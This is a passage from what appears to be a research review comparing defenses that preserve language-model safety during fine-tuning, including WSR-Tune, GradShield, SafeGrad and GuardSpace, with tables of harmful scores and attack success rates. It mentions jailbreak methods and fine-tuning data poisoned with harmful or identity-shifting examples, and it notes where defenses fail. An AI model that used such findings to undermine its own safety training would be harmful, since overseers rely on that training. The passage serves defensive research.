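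Freezing every entry for a direction $u_j$ would give $\Delta W u_j = 0$, which satisfies sense (c) for that direction. WSR-Tune freezes only the entries with the largest safety gradients, so it enforces (c) only in part, and its criterion for choosing those entries is closer to (b). The rotation and the choice of frozen entries stay fixed throughout fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues tested a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on plain harmful requests and on three jailbreak methods, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP. The average score for unsafe behavior was 53.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced it to 34.0, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4. WSR-Tune, which froze 10% of the rotated coefficients, reduced it to 14.7. The two runs that froze 10% differ only in the coordinates and the resulting choice of frozen entries.

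The result also fits Wei and colleagues' experiments, in which freezing weights failed, though a score of 14.7 is still far from complete protection.

### Simpler methods

Projection methods are worth their extra complexity only if they work better than simpler ones. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared SafeInstr and Safe LoRA with their own method, which filters the training data, on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model to summarize dialogues, adding 100 problematic examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for three kinds of problematic data.

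| Defense | Explicit harmful answers | Milder toxic conversations | Data that shifts the model's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| SafeInstr | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| Safe LoRA | 99 | 18 | 62 |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Safe LoRA, the only projection method Hu and colleagues tested, barely helped. SafeInstr was much better on the two less explicit kinds of data but failed on the explicit kind. Safe LoRA did far better in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where its harmful score averaged 6.8. Both groups took explicit harmful answers from the same source, but they used different models and main tasks, and Hu and colleagues' learning rate was two to six times as high, depending on the data. A defense's performance in one setup is therefore a poor guide to its performance in another.

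GradShield uses the same kind of inner product as SafeGrad, but to filter the training data instead of changing the update. It scores each training example by the inner product between the update it would cause and the gradient of a safety measure, then discards the worst examples. Its success suggests that gradient geometry can identify dangerous data, even if subtracting one component of the gradient is not the best use of that information.

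Lowering the learning rate is an even simpler option. Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps generally did more damage, but the main comparisons for SafeGrad, AsFT and GuardSpace don't include ordinary fine-tuning with a reduced learning rate. The closest baseline is Lisa, which alternates between user data and safety data and penalizes drift between the two phases. In Yi and colleagues' sentiment experiments, Lisa's average harmful score was 32.8, compared with 4.0 for SafeGrad. But Lisa also changes the training schedule, so this result doesn't show how well smaller steps alone would work.

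*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues) proposes merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, without any safety data. If the merge is a weighted average, it multiplies the whole fine-tuning update by a number below 1. It would be a useful comparison for AsFT in particular, because it shrinks the update without using an alignment direction.

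Repairing a model after fine-tuning may be even simpler. *Safety at One Shot* reports that training on a single safety example fully restored the safety of fine-tuned models, however many harmful examples they had been trained on, without making them less useful. Guo and colleagues similarly restored refusals with ten examples. If so little data is enough, methods that use safety examples throughout training, such as SafeGrad, may get much of their benefit from those examples rather than from projection. This explanation is less plausible for GuardSpace, which uses harmful prompts to build its projector but never trains on refusals.

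### From low harmful scores to independence

The methods also differ in how far their tests go beyond the data used to build the constraint.

| Method | When it computes the directions | Basis for the constraint | Tests beyond that basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Every step | 100 safety examples | 1,000 other prompts from the same dataset family; up to 25% harmful data |
| OGPSA | Every 5 or 30 steps | About 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers | Ten benchmarks; one jailbreak method |
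| GuardSpace | Once | 520 harmful prompts | New prompts from other datasets; up to 20% harmful data; eight passes |
| AsFT | Once | Weights of an aligned and an unaligned model | Several harmful datasets; up to 20% harmful data; 500 to 2,500 examples |
| WSR-Tune | Once | Harmful prompts with refusals | Plain requests and three jailbreak methods |

GuardSpace tests the widest range of sources for the protected prompts, but most of its test prompts state the harmful request plainly. WSR-Tune covers disguised and adversarial requests better. OGPSA reduced the success rate of one optimization-based jailbreak from 54% to 24% after preference training. Since OGPSA protects general ability and not safety, this result mainly suggests that the projection didn't create an obvious weakness.

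In most of these tests, the training data contain compliant answers to harmful requests. The old and new behaviors then directly contradict each other, and a successful defense stops the model from learning the new one. Much of the interest in projection comes from a different problem, the spillover from harmless training, but on harmless data there was often little damage to prevent. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean news data left the harmful score at 2.4 in Yang and colleagues' experiments. On clean mathematics data, Zhang et al. measured 8.8 for LoRA, 2.8 for GuardSpace and 2.4 for AsFT. The last two differ by about one answer if the test had 250 prompts, as the spacing of most of the scores suggests.

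A low harmful score is also a much weaker condition than behavioral independence, which requires the old outputs to stay the same. After training on film reviews, GuardSpace's harmful score was 1.2, lower than the original model's 2.4. Unless random sampling explains the difference, some answers to harmful prompts must have changed, though in the safe direction. Other changes, such as vaguer refusals or a curt apology in place of a helpful warning, would not affect the score.

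A defense can lower the harmfulness score by making the model worse, because a model that refuses everything or can no longer write a coherent answer produces little harmful content. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* argues for measuring safety in relation to what the model can do. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task is only a partial check, because a model can classify film reviews perfectly while refusing ordinary questions.

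Computing SafeGrad's KL loss on harmful requests held out of training would measure independence more directly, because the loss reflects any change in the probabilities of the answers, including changes too small to turn a refusal into compliance. Computing it on jailbreaks as well would show whether a constraint preserves the model's behavior on unfamiliar prompts or only on prompts that resemble the stored ones.
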